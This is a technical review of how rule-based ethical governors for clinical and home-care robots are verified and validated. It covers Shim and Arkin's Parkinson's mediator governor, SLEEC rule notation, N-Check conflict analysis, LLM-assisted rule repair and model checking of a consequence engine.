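# Validating rule-based ethical governors for robots in clinical settings before deployment

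## What an ethical governor in a care robot does, and what must be shown before use

An ethical governor is a separate layer of software that applies explicit rules to a robot's situation or planned action, and blocks, changes or adds behaviour when a rule applies. Roboticists designed the first one for autonomous weapons. Later versions moved into health care, where a robot may remind a patient to take medicine or sit in on a conversation between a patient and a caregiver. Before such a robot is used with patients, its makers need evidence that the governor follows its rules and that the rules suit the patients and caregivers involved. A governor can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing, because a rule is bad for a particular patient or because the sensors gave it wrong information.

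In one example, a person with Parkinson's disease sits at a table with a caregiver and sorts a week's pills into a grid, with a column for each day and rows for morning, noon, evening and bedtime. The caregiver prompts and acknowledges each step. A small humanoid robot stands nearby and receives input from microphones, a camera and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat. It takes no action for most of the session. If the patient starts shouting or gets up to leave, or if the caregiver offers a drug that has caused the patient a reaction before, the governor makes the robot turn its head, gesture and speak. An intervention is any action, block or alert that would not have happened without the governor. The governor can err by failing to intervene when it should (a missed intervention) or by intervening when it should not (a needless intervention).

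The scene is close to a real research plan. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) presents such a governor and gives weekly medication sorting as an example of a task for trying it. *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot* (Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz, 2019), co-written by two of the project's collaborators at Tufts University, works out the sorting task in detail, including the grid and the caregiver's cues, for a different robot that coaches the patient directly. There is some demand for a robot in this role. Caregivers in *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) wanted one that would answer repetitive questions for them and steer an agitated person towards more pleasant subjects. This would relieve caregivers, but patients may want something else.

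### From the military governor to the patient's table

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the ethical governor to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which built one for automated targeting. The name alludes to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's version sat between a drone's control software and its weapons, and its basic output was permission to fire, granted or withheld. Whenever the control software proposed lethal force, the governor put the available evidence in logical form and compared it with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It withheld permission if the attack violated any prohibition or if no obligation required it. In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside the zone where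 it had permission to attack, but the governor suppressed the strike because of a prohibition on striking cultural property. When an attack passed these checks, a further stage searched for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage.

Arkin's group assumed that the drone could tell targets from bystanders. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies supplied the necessary facts as part of the scenario. Anyone who tests a governor in a clinic can do the same, but the test then won't show whether the robot can establish those facts itself.

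Arkin told Robohub that the architecture was meant to generalise beyond particular circumstances, and gave the health-care governor as an example. The US National Science Foundation funded the health-care project for five years to study facial masking in early Parkinson's disease. *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) defines masking, or hypomimia, as the reduction or loss of spontaneous facial movement and emotional expression. It ranges from less frequent blinking to a fixed face and usually worsens as the disease advances. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson’s disease* (Gaiera, O’Shea and colleagues, 2026) puts its prevalence at 39% to 65% of patients. *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson’s disease* cites a figure of up to 92% over the course of the illness, but warns that it rests on a crude four-point rating.

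Parkinson's disease can mask a person's facial expressions, but the feelings remain. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants a surprise gift. Of the patients, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of healthy controls, but only 36% of the patients produced the kind of smile that reaches the eyes. In one study that Gaiera and colleagues review, 284 clinicians and students judged patients with heavier masking to be more depressed, less sociable and less mentally competent than patients with lighter masking. According to Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, people with Parkinson's can report their own states accurately, but listeners often ignore what they say when their faces are inexpressive.

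The project set out to reduce that misreading. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin wrote that the goal was to give each person a true representation of what the other was experiencing, not to "fix" the relationship. The project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes two software components. An ethical adaptor estimates the patient's shame or embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and produces subtle body language in the robot when the empathy is too low. The governor is for more extreme situations, in which someone has crossed a boundary of acceptable conduct.

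Shim and Arkin's intervening ethical governor does a different job from the military one. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, defines a rule-based governor as a module that allows or disallows a system's actions according to whether they would break existing rules. The Ethical Layer in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) likewise evaluates the robot's behaviour before the robot carries it out. Governors of this kind filter proposed actions, but Shim and Arkin's has no proposed action to inspect. It monitors two people and, as Dennis and Fisher note, acts only when ethical considerations prompt it.

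The two kinds of governor need very different tests. To test a filter, the tester presents a situation and a proposed action, then checks whether the filter correctly permits or vetoes it. An intervening governor has to be tested on a stretch of human conversation, and the tester must judge whether it should act, when, and with what words and gesture. Doing nothing can be an error. The 2015 design also has no component to check whether the sentence the robot is about to speak is itself an affront to the patient. A robot that both fetches medicine and mediates would presumably need both kinds of governor.

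### How the 2015 design turns sensor data into an intervention

Shim and Arkin kept the military governor's two parts, evidential reasoning and rule application, but replaced its constraints with if-then rules because a yes-or-no output was no longer enough.

Before the session, the system uses the patient's medical history and any instructions from the doctor to build a list of risks specific to that patient. During the session, microphones record the patient and the caregiver, a camera tracks posture and position, and a seat sensor detects whether anyone is sitting down.

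Software then converts this material into twelve logical assertions, each either true or false, with names such as PatientVoiceOverThreshold and PatientUndetectedInSeat. It stores them in a shared memory that Shim and Arkin call the evidence blackboard. The assertions don't record how loud a voice was or how confident the software was, so a voice one decibel over the limit produces the same assertion as a scream.

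Next, a rule interpreter checks the condition of each active rule against the blackboard. If the condition is true, the rule fires and emits the response signal with the same number as the rule, from g1 to g6. When several rules fire together, the governor ranks them by priorities that an expert set beforehand. Safety comes first, on the advice of the occupational-therapy specialist who reviewed the rules. If two rules of equal priority fire, the governor picks one at random.

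The signals lead to four sets of possible actions, for anger, quietness, leaving and danger. Yelling, foul language and interrupting all lead to the anger set. The governor picks one spoken cue and one gesture from the relevant set, again at random if there are several. The robot can speak only one line at a time, but it can combine gestures from different sets if they don't need the same motors. For example, if the safety and foul-language rules fire at once, the robot says a line from the danger set, "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." It may also add a gesture from the anger set if the motors for that gesture are free.

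The governor keeps a short history of its interventions, including how long each took and how well it worked. If a violation continues after an intervention, the governor counts that intervention as ineffective and does not repeat it.

### The six rules

Shim and Arkin took six rules from clinical manuals and related literature. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, using foul language, interrupting or being too quiet, and the other two are obligations (staying in the session and safety). They say the list can be extended, and they chose these six partly because a robot could detect the behaviours involved.

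| Rule | Condition for firing | What the design leaves open | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual level for too long | Decibel margin and duration | Asks whether the patient is upset, or suggests calming down |
| Foul language | Speech recognition finds foul words, and their number passes a limit | The limit | Same as for yelling |
| Interrupting | The patient's speech overlaps the caregiver's and is not a listening noise such as "uh-huh" | Nothing: one overlap is enough | Same as for yelling |
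| Too quiet | The patient's voice stays below a set level for too long | Level and duration | Asks how the patient feels, asks for an answer, or tells a joke |
| Staying in the session | The seat sensor detects nobody for too long | Duration | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety | The patient or the caregiver is in a situation on the list of known risks | The contents of the list | Warns both people and asks them to stop |

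The yelling rule shows how much depends on the open values. During the first few minutes the system measures the patient's average loudness in decibels, α. The rule then fires when

loudness > α + τ(voice), for longer than τ(time),

where τ(voice) is the margin above the patient's own average and τ(time) is the permitted duration. In the rule's logical form this becomes PatientVoiceOverThreshold AND YellingOverTimeThreshold. Shim and Arkin left both values for later experiments to settle.

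In a hypothetical example, the margin is 10 decibels and the duration is three seconds. A patient who averages 60 decibels in the opening minutes triggers the rule above 70. A patient who arrives upset and averages 68 triggers it only above 78, so the rule allows louder shouting from someone who was already loud. A very soft-spoken patient who averages 50 triggers it just by speaking up to be heard. Raising the margin reduces needless interventions but increases missed ones. Changing either value in effect creates a new governor, so earlier test results do not automatically apply.

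Random choices also make the governor harder to test. The anger set lists two sentences and two gestures, which makes four combinations. If each is equally likely, a tester has to run the same situation eleven times to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular combination at least once. One successful demonstration tests only one of the four. Some entries are placeholders ("appropriate jokes", "other appropriate hand gesture"), which testers can't check until someone specifies the actual joke or gesture.

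A more serious problem is that five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct. A caregiver who shouts at, insults or talks over the patient triggers nothing unless the situation is on the risk list. This fits badly with the project's premise that caregivers misjudge patients. The origin of the rules may explain the gap. The three anger rules come mainly from a 2006 manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, supplemented by a page on controlling anger and another on handling angry patients. These sources may be sensible guides for the staff they address, but they are not evidence about what a raised voice or an interruption means in a person with Parkinson's disease.

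Shim, Arkin and a third colleague later built a narrower version of the full design, which older people judged from videos. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that the robot sensed how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take medicine. The four scenarios were yelling, quiet, staying in the room and safety first, and did not include foul language or interruption.

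### Verification, validation and the four places where failure can enter

Dennis and Fisher observe that errors can arise both in programming stated rules into a machine and in stating the rules so that they reflect human values. Verification addresses the first kind of error by checking that the governor does what its rules say. Validation addresses the second by checking that the rules, as the robot carries them out, are right for the patients and the setting.

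The interrupting rule needs both verification and validation. Its written description refers to a patient who interrupts "excessively", but its logical form contains no count and fires on a single overlap. A governor that fires on one overlap therefore follows the formula but not the description, and whoever verifies it has to decide which text is the rule. Adding a count could remove the mismatch, but verification would still not show whether an interruption from this patient signals anger, as the description asserts. This is doubtful because about 90% of people with Parkinson's have some communication impairment, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to Conversation*, and Gaiera and colleagues list irregular rhythm and unexpected pauses among the changes in speech. A caregiver who mistakes a pause for the end of a turn will start talking, and the two will overlap if the patient carries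 on.

A failure can occur in perception, in the rules, in the reasoning that applies them, or in delivery (what the robot says and does). If a test records only the robot's behaviour, the tester often cannot tell which of these caused a bad intervention. For example, if the robot tells a laughing patient to calm down, the microphone software may have mistaken laughter for yelling, the threshold may be too low, or the governor may have drawn on the wrong action set. The tester also needs a log of the assertions on the blackboard, the rules that fired and the cue that the governor selected.

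How well a governor perceives its surroundings depends heavily on the patient. The foul-language rule needs speech recognition, and *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* reports recognition rates of 82% for speakers of normal intelligibility, 49% for those with moderate impairment and 3.9% for those with profound impairment. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson’s disease* reports a word error rate below 15% for both people with Parkinson's and healthy controls, but 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, whose speech was more severely affected. A governor that recognises the speech of early-stage patients well may therefore fail as their disease progresses. The safety rule requires perception that is harder still, since Winfield and colleagues note that risk and context are difficult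 to perceive accurately even in controlled surroundings.

Evidence about perception has to come from real sensors and people like the intended patients. Testers can use recordings that humans have labelled with the correct answers, or a silent trial, in which the governor runs in the real setting and records its decisions without carrying them out. A simulation that feeds the governor ready-made assertions does not test perception. Model checking automatically searches every state of a formal model for a sequence of events that breaks a stated property. It can show what would follow from a false assertion, but not how often the sensors will produce one.

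The rules can be wrong even when the robot perceives the patient perfectly. The quietness rule treats a lack of audible speech as a sign that the patient is withdrawn. But Parkinsonian changes can make the voice quieter, as *Suffering and loss in Lewy body dementia* describes in a related disease, and Gaiera and colleagues warn that other people mistake such changes for disinterest or apathy. A robot that asks a soft-spoken patient "Do you feel bad?" would be repeating the mistake the project was meant to prevent, and in front of the caregiver. Shim and Arkin suggest using posture and gaze to confirm withdrawal, but a stiff body and a fixed stare are also Parkinsonian symptoms.

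Rules may also be missing. Nallur objects to rule-based systems in general because the designer must decide in advance which rules to include, so the system will struggle with situations the designer did not foresee. Logical analysis can find rules that contradict each other and some situations that no rule covers, particularly when designers write the rules in a structured notation such as SLEEC, which is for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. But it cannot establish that silence means distress. Testers need the judgement of clinicians, patients and carers for that, and eventually trials that observe how the interventions affect the people involved.

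Engineers can check the governor's reasoning more thoroughly than its other parts because it works on a finite set of true-or-false assertions. Dennis and Fisher argue that a modular design lets engineers verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the components that supply its evidence. The history filter is an obvious candidate for this kind of verification. The safety set contains only one spoken line, so if the danger continues after the robot has said it, the filter will class that action as ineffective and bar its repetition. The robot may then have only gestures left while the patient is still at risk. Shim and Arkin do not specify whether the filter removes the sentence or only that pairing of sentence and gesture, and they mention no exception for safety. A model checker could look for this sequence, given a property such as "while a known risk persists, a spoken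 warning remains available". Simulated scenarios might also expose it, but only if the simulated danger continues after the first warning.

Even if every earlier stage works correctly, a patient could still miss a safety warning because the robot's speech is hard to follow. Wilson and colleagues tested their medication-sorting robot, a Nao (the small humanoid that Arkin's project also planned to use), with 20 students and then with 10 people with Parkinson's. On a five-point scale, the students' average rating was 3.67 and the patients' was 2.60. Wilson and colleagues did not compare the ratings statistically because the setups differed slightly, but some patients gave specific reasons in interviews: the robot talked too fast, did not speak clearly or would not repeat itself.

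Tone matters as well as audibility. In *Conversation Barriers and Strategies Used by People With Parkinson's and Their Partners*, some partners stressed gentle reminders and sensitive, careful feedback, which is hard to achieve with a line drawn at random from a short list. Reviewers can judge wording and timing from a script or a video, but only trials with the physical robot and people from the intended group can establish whether a patient hears the robot, understands it and takes it as help.

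## Logical analysis of the rules: conflicts, gaps and excessive restrictions

Logical analysis can reveal some faults in a governor's rules before anyone switches on a robot. Two rules may require opposite actions at the same moment, or a rule that protects a patient's right to refuse help may stop the robot from helping a patient who can't speak. Software can search for such faults if the rules are in a precise notation such as SLEEC, which researchers have tried on several care systems.

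### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a method for writing SLEEC rules, using the example of a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. A group that might include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts from a principle such as autonomy. The principle is too abstract for a robot to act on, so the group chooses an observable proxy for it, which for autonomy could be the user's assent or instructions. The group then matches the proxy to a capability of the robot, such as speech recognition. If the robot has no suitable capability, engineers must add one or the group must drop the rule. The match yields a preliminary rule that when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.

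Next, the group looks for harm the rule could cause. Opening the curtains on someone half dressed would invade their privacy, so the group adds a defeater: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But this overrides the user's wishes and could upset them, so the group adds another defeater: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains. The group repeats this process until another round would add no confidence. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and present the method as a proof of concept.

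The distress defeater depends heavily on the robot's sensors. The dressing robot would infer distress from speech and facial expression, so it could leave the curtains closed when a patient with a masked face is very upset. It is also debatable whether distress should outweigh privacy when the person at the window is undressed. Stakeholders have to decide this, because it can't be settled by checking the rules' logic.

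### The notation and the meaning of "unless"

In the formal version of the language, a rule has this shape, with optional parts in round brackets:

```
when Event (and condition) then Response (within time)
unless condition (then Response)
```

Events happen at an instant and have capitalised names, such as HumanOnFloor. Measures are readings the robot can take at any moment, and their names start with a lowercase letter, such as humanAssents. A rule can have several defeaters, and the word "otherwise" can introduce a fallback for when the robot misses a deadline.

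Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out what "unless" should mean in such a rule. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and nothing more. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open what Ana does in Rome, where she might still join remotely. A bare defeater therefore cancels a duty without imposing the opposite duty. To forbid the action, the writer has to add what should happen "in which case". On this reading, the curtain rule becomes three conditionals joined together:

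(asks ∧ dressed → open) ∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain) ∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open)

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) keeps the same overall pattern for rules but objects that treating "unless" as a separate connective leads to inconsistencies when a rule chains several "unless" clauses.

Stacked defeaters are also ambiguous. In the translation that Troquard and colleagues adopt, a later defeater matters only if all the earlier ones hold too. They mention another bracketing, which fits the account in Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, where the last defeater whose condition is true decides the response. The curtain rule gives the same result either way, but this hypothetical rule does not: when a medicine is due, remind the patient, unless the patient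 is asleep, in which case wait, unless the medicine is critical, in which case call a nurse. If the patient is awake and the medicine is critical, the robot reminds the patient under Troquard's translation but calls a nurse under the other bracketing. A team should settle which reading its tools use before it trusts their results.

### Four faults of a rule set

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the main faults a rule set can have and presents N-Check, a method for finding them. The definitions all refer to timelines, which are sequences of timestamped events and readings. The examples below are from the paper or are simple variants of its examples.

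| Fault | Definition | Care example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation can arise in which the robot will break a rule whatever it does next | One rule tells the robot to keep a fallen patient company, and another forbids this when it calls for support. If the fall and the call coincide, the robot must break one of them |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would permit no new behaviour | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if other rules make the robot signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal |
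| Insufficiency | The rules permit something that people have listed as a concern | "Open the curtains on request unless the patient is undressed" cancels the duty to open them but does not forbid it, so the robot may still expose the patient |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules rule out something that people have listed as a purpose | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it can never stay with the patient for half an hour |

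A conflict between rules is "vacuous" if it arises every time a rule applies, and "situational" if it arises only in particular circumstances. For example, a conflict is vacuous if one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids opening them until 40 minutes after the request.

The checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness both test whether two sets of timelines overlap. Let L(R) be the set of timelines that obey every rule in the set R, L(c) the set that contain an unwanted behaviour c, and L(p) the set that achieve a purpose p. The rules are insufficient if L(R) ∩ L(c) is not empty, because some permitted timeline contains the unwanted behaviour. They are over-restrictive if L(R) ∩ L(p) is empty, because no permitted timeline achieves the purpose. People must write the list of concerns or purposes for these checks, whereas checks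 for conflict and redundancy require only the rules.

The order of repair also matters, because an unresolved conflict can hide a gap. If no timeline obeys all the rules after a patient falls, no permitted timeline contains a fall, and a check for harm after falls will find nothing wrong. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, advise fixing vacuous conflicts first, then situational ones, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last.

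### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate the analysis on ALMI, a project that used a mobile robot with an arm to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps cook a pasta dish and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. These are the sample rules, with the revised version of R3 in the last row:

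| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | Inform the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind later |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user does not assent: make no call for 4 minutes |
| R3′ | HumanOnFloor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user does not assent and is responsive: make no call for 1 minute |

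R3 came from the principle of autonomy and uses assent as a proxy for it. Calinescu and colleagues say its ban lasts four minutes in their table of rules but three in their discussion of the rule. The timeline below uses four. The user falls at minute 0, is awake and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

| Minute | Event | R2 | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fall and refusal | Does not apply yet | Forbids a call until minute 4 | Forbids a call until minute 1 |
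| 1 | Smoke alarm | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids a call | Ban ends |
| 3 | R2's deadline | Broken if the robot has not called | Still forbids a call | Has allowed a call for two minutes |
| 4 | No new event | Deadline has passed | Ban ends, a minute too late | No ban |

The robot cannot comply with both R2 and R3 if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. When the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minutes *a* and *a* + 2, but R3 forbids one until minute 4. The rules therefore conflict if *a* + 2 ≤ 4, which means *a* ≤ 2. With a three-minute ban, they would conflict only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

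Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes. Strictly, an alarm at minute 3 still leaves the robot time to act within the rules, between minutes 4 and 5. A conflict check would therefore find no conflict in that case, even though the robot would wait for a minute beside a person on the floor while the alarm sounded.

R3 has a worse effect on an unconscious user. Such a person can't assent, so humanAssents is false, and the exception replaces the duty to call with a ban on calling. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot would never call for an unresponsive person after a fall, and they class this as over-restrictiveness because it defeats the system's safety purpose. On a literal reading, the ban expires after four minutes, but no rule then requires a call, so a robot that calls only when a rule requires it would still not call.

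R3′ addresses both faults. The shorter ban leaves time to obey R2 when the alarm follows the fall. The added condition, userResponsive, limits the ban to people who can answer, so the ordinary duty to call within four minutes now covers an unconscious user. This requires the robot to have a new ability to detect whether the user is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to detect a response. If it mistakes a groan or a voice on the television for an answer, the ban will again apply to an unconscious user.

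### What the revised rule leaves open

After R3′'s one-minute ban ends, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call for a responsive user who refused. A robot therefore complies whether it calls at 61 seconds against the user's wishes or never calls. The formal semantics in the N-Check paper make this gap more serious because they evaluate a rule's conditions at the moment of the triggering event. Someone who refuses help after a fall and loses consciousness two minutes later gets no new protection unless the robot registers a second HumanOnFloor event. The designers could require the robot to ask again every minute, or to call if the person is still on the floor after a set time. That choice depends on how long a refusal should count, which is a clinical and ethical question.

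R2 and R3′ can also still conflict over the smoke alarm, though in fewer cases. Suppose the alarm sounds and the robot, which has two minutes to call, has not yet called when the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. R2 then requires a call within 30 seconds, while R3′ forbids one for 60 seconds. This still meets N-Check's definition of a situational conflict. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids the conflict, but the rules allow it to wait. The conflict would be removed if R3′ banned calls only when no smoke alarm is active.

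Calinescu and colleagues do give the alarm priority when they describe how the running robot would enforce the rules. But they also say the robot would block a call after a fall unless the user assents, and they don't mention whether the user is responsive. Taken literally, this would bring back the fault that R3′ was written to fix. A clean result from the checker applies only to the exact wording it checked.

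### How the two checkers work

One checker compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a formal language for describing which events may happen and in what order, with an event called "tock" marking each unit of time. The model checker FDR then explores everything that can happen when two rules apply together. The rules conflict if FDR reaches a deadlock, a point from which the robot can't continue without breaking one of them. The checker also reports a redundancy if obeying one rule always means obeying the other. The same approach can check a model of the robot's design against the rules.

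The results of logical analysis are hard for non-specialists to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) shows the raw output for two conflicting rules about calling support after a fall. The output consists of a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a row of tocks (time steps), with no indication of what went wrong.

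N-Check, with its tool LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole rule set at once. It translates every rule into a logical formula about events and times. The rule "when the user falls, call support within 10 minutes" becomes

for every fall f there is a call c such that time(f) ≤ time(c) ≤ time(f) + 10.

The tool then adds a statement of the possible fault and uses a solver to check whether any timeline satisfies both the rules and that statement. To test a rule for redundancy, it combines the other rules with a statement that someone breaks the rule being tested. If no timeline fits, the other rules already guarantee that rule. The tool traces the solver's proof back to the rules and highlights the clauses responsible. To test for insufficiency, it adds a concern, and any timeline the solver finds is an example of the harm.

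The curtain example in the table shows that pairwise analysis can miss redundant rules. The rule about signalling and the rule about opening the curtains after a signal together make the 30-minute rule redundant, though neither does so alone. LEGOS-SLEEC can miss situational conflicts. Finding all of them would require finding every situation from which all possible continuations fail, which is harder than finding one timeline that fits the rules. The tool looks for states in which a rule applies while other rules block its response. Feng and colleagues argue that every conflict found this way is real, but they say the method misses a class they call transitive situational conflicts. Some situational conflicts may therefore exist even when the tool reports none.

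Computing time is a smaller worry. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete even when the rules contain no time limits, so no known method is fast on every set. But the sets people write are small, and LEGOS-SLEEC took less than 50 seconds on a laptop for each one in the N-Check study.

### What the checks have found

The N-Check study covered nine systems with 233 rules in total. Four of the systems were for health or social care: the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, DAISY, which guides patients through emergency-department triage, and a network of body sensors that detects emergencies. The others included a forest-protection drone, a factory robot and software for monitoring drivers.

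| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficiencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DAISY | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Body sensors | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Five systems outside care | 108 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| All nine | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives a total of 62 issues, but the genuine issues in its results table add up to 68, and its repairs table covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The total is therefore uncertain, but insufficiency was clearly the most common fault N-Check found. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already reviewed their rules by hand.

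The 20 situational conflicts show why a manual review isn't enough. Each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the system could read, so a reviewer would have to think of that exact combination to find the conflict.

All six false alarms came from the insufficiency check, and the study's stakeholders blamed concerns that were worded too generally. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers decided what counted as a false alarm, after some debate over questions such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. All eight were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the colleagues who built the tool, and the list includes no patients or carers. The study is good evidence that the tool finds real inconsistencies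 in rules written by experts, but much weaker evidence that the repaired rules suit patients.

The stakeholders added a rule in 60% of repairs, refined one in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. An added rule can clash with existing ones, so the team has to run the checks again after every repair.

Later work has mostly focused on making the results easier to use. Kolyakov and colleagues removed irrelevant readings from the diagnoses and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version, though some of the gain came from automatic completion in the new editor. The new diagnoses helped less with insufficiency, especially when the tool listed more than four rules that might be relevant.

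*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies LEGOS-SLEEC to a system that tracks a patient's vital signs. The tool found a conflict that arises when the patient restricts consent during outdoor tracking. The new consent forbids the tracking, but a rule still requires the system to continue, so the controller gets stuck. The designers had planned for consent to change, but not during a task.

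### Help from language models

Kleijwegt and colleagues built SLEEC-LLM, which passes the pairwise checker's output to a large language model. The model describes the conflict in plain English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups with expertise in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to fix each rule set, which contained four planted faults. Both groups fixed all four with the model's help, one of them in half the time, but without it each ran out of time after fixing two. Participants found the explanations useful, but some of the suggested repairs contained syntax errors.

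Success in this test meant a rule set without conflicts, so a bad repair could pass. The tool can propose deleting a rule. Deleting R3 would end its conflict with the smoke-alarm rule, but it would also remove the user's right to refuse help and the duty to call after a fall. Someone who knows why each rule is there has to approve the change.

Language models can also supply knowledge that the checkers lack. A checker treats the names of events as arbitrary symbols, so it can miss contradictions that are obvious to a person. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning in the same circumstances. The checker finds no conflict because it has no information that the two actions are incompatible. GPT-4 correctly identified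 the contradiction. The paper's method, RAINCOAT, prompts a language model for relations of this kind, uses logical rules to filter out inconsistent suggestions and then has stakeholders review the rest.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

A language model might also suggest concerns, but someone still has to decide which ones to list. The insufficiency check compares the rules only with listed concerns. It would find the gap in R3′ if someone entered the concern "the user refuses help, remains on the floor for ten minutes and the robot does not call". Without that entry, the checker would not report the timeline, because it breaks no rule. Calinescu and colleagues list determining when a rule set is "sufficient" among the field's open problems, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop looking.

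The same limit would apply to Shim and Arkin's governor, which has no rule against a caregiver shouting at the patient. The tool could produce an example of this gap if the list of concerns included "the caregiver shouts and the robot does nothing", but the rule set could pass if the list, like most of the rules, covered only the patient's behaviour. Patients are the most likely to think of that concern, and the N-Check study's list of stakeholders did not include any.

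## Model checking: whether the robot's design can break its rules

A robot can break sound rules if its designers put its actions in the wrong order or made one too slow. Model checking can find such faults because it searches every sequence of events possible in a formal model of the governor and the robot.

A state is a complete description of the model at one moment. In Shim and Arkin's governor, for example, one state might be that the patient is at risk, the robot has given its warning and the history filter has barred the robot from repeating it. A property is a precise statement that should hold throughout every run of the model, such as "while a known risk persists, a spoken warning remains available". If the checker finds a run that breaks the property, it returns that run as a counterexample, which engineers can follow step by step. If it finishes the search without finding a counterexample,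 it has proved the property for the model.

The main practical limit on model checking is the number of states. Shim and Arkin's twelve true-or-false assertions have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations at any one moment, which is a small number to search. Timers, the record of past interventions and the random choice of cues all multiply that number.

### A robot, two people and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a governor called a consequence engine. The engine simulates every action open to the robot, predicts how each would affect the robot and the people nearby, and passes on only the least harmful. Winfield had already run a version on small laboratory robots. The team rewrote the engine in a simple language so that AJPF, a model checker for Java programs, could search it.

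The engine's scoring scheme gives a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. For each action, the engine adds up the scores for humans, and it keeps the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot, and the robot takes whichever brings it closest to its goal. The robot will therefore bump into a person to stop them falling. It will also fall into the hole if every other action involves bumping into someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering is too simple for many situations, since it can't treat the robot's destruction as worse than a minor harm to a person.

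Their test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second person. The team therefore proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in. A "belief" is information stored in the robot's software.

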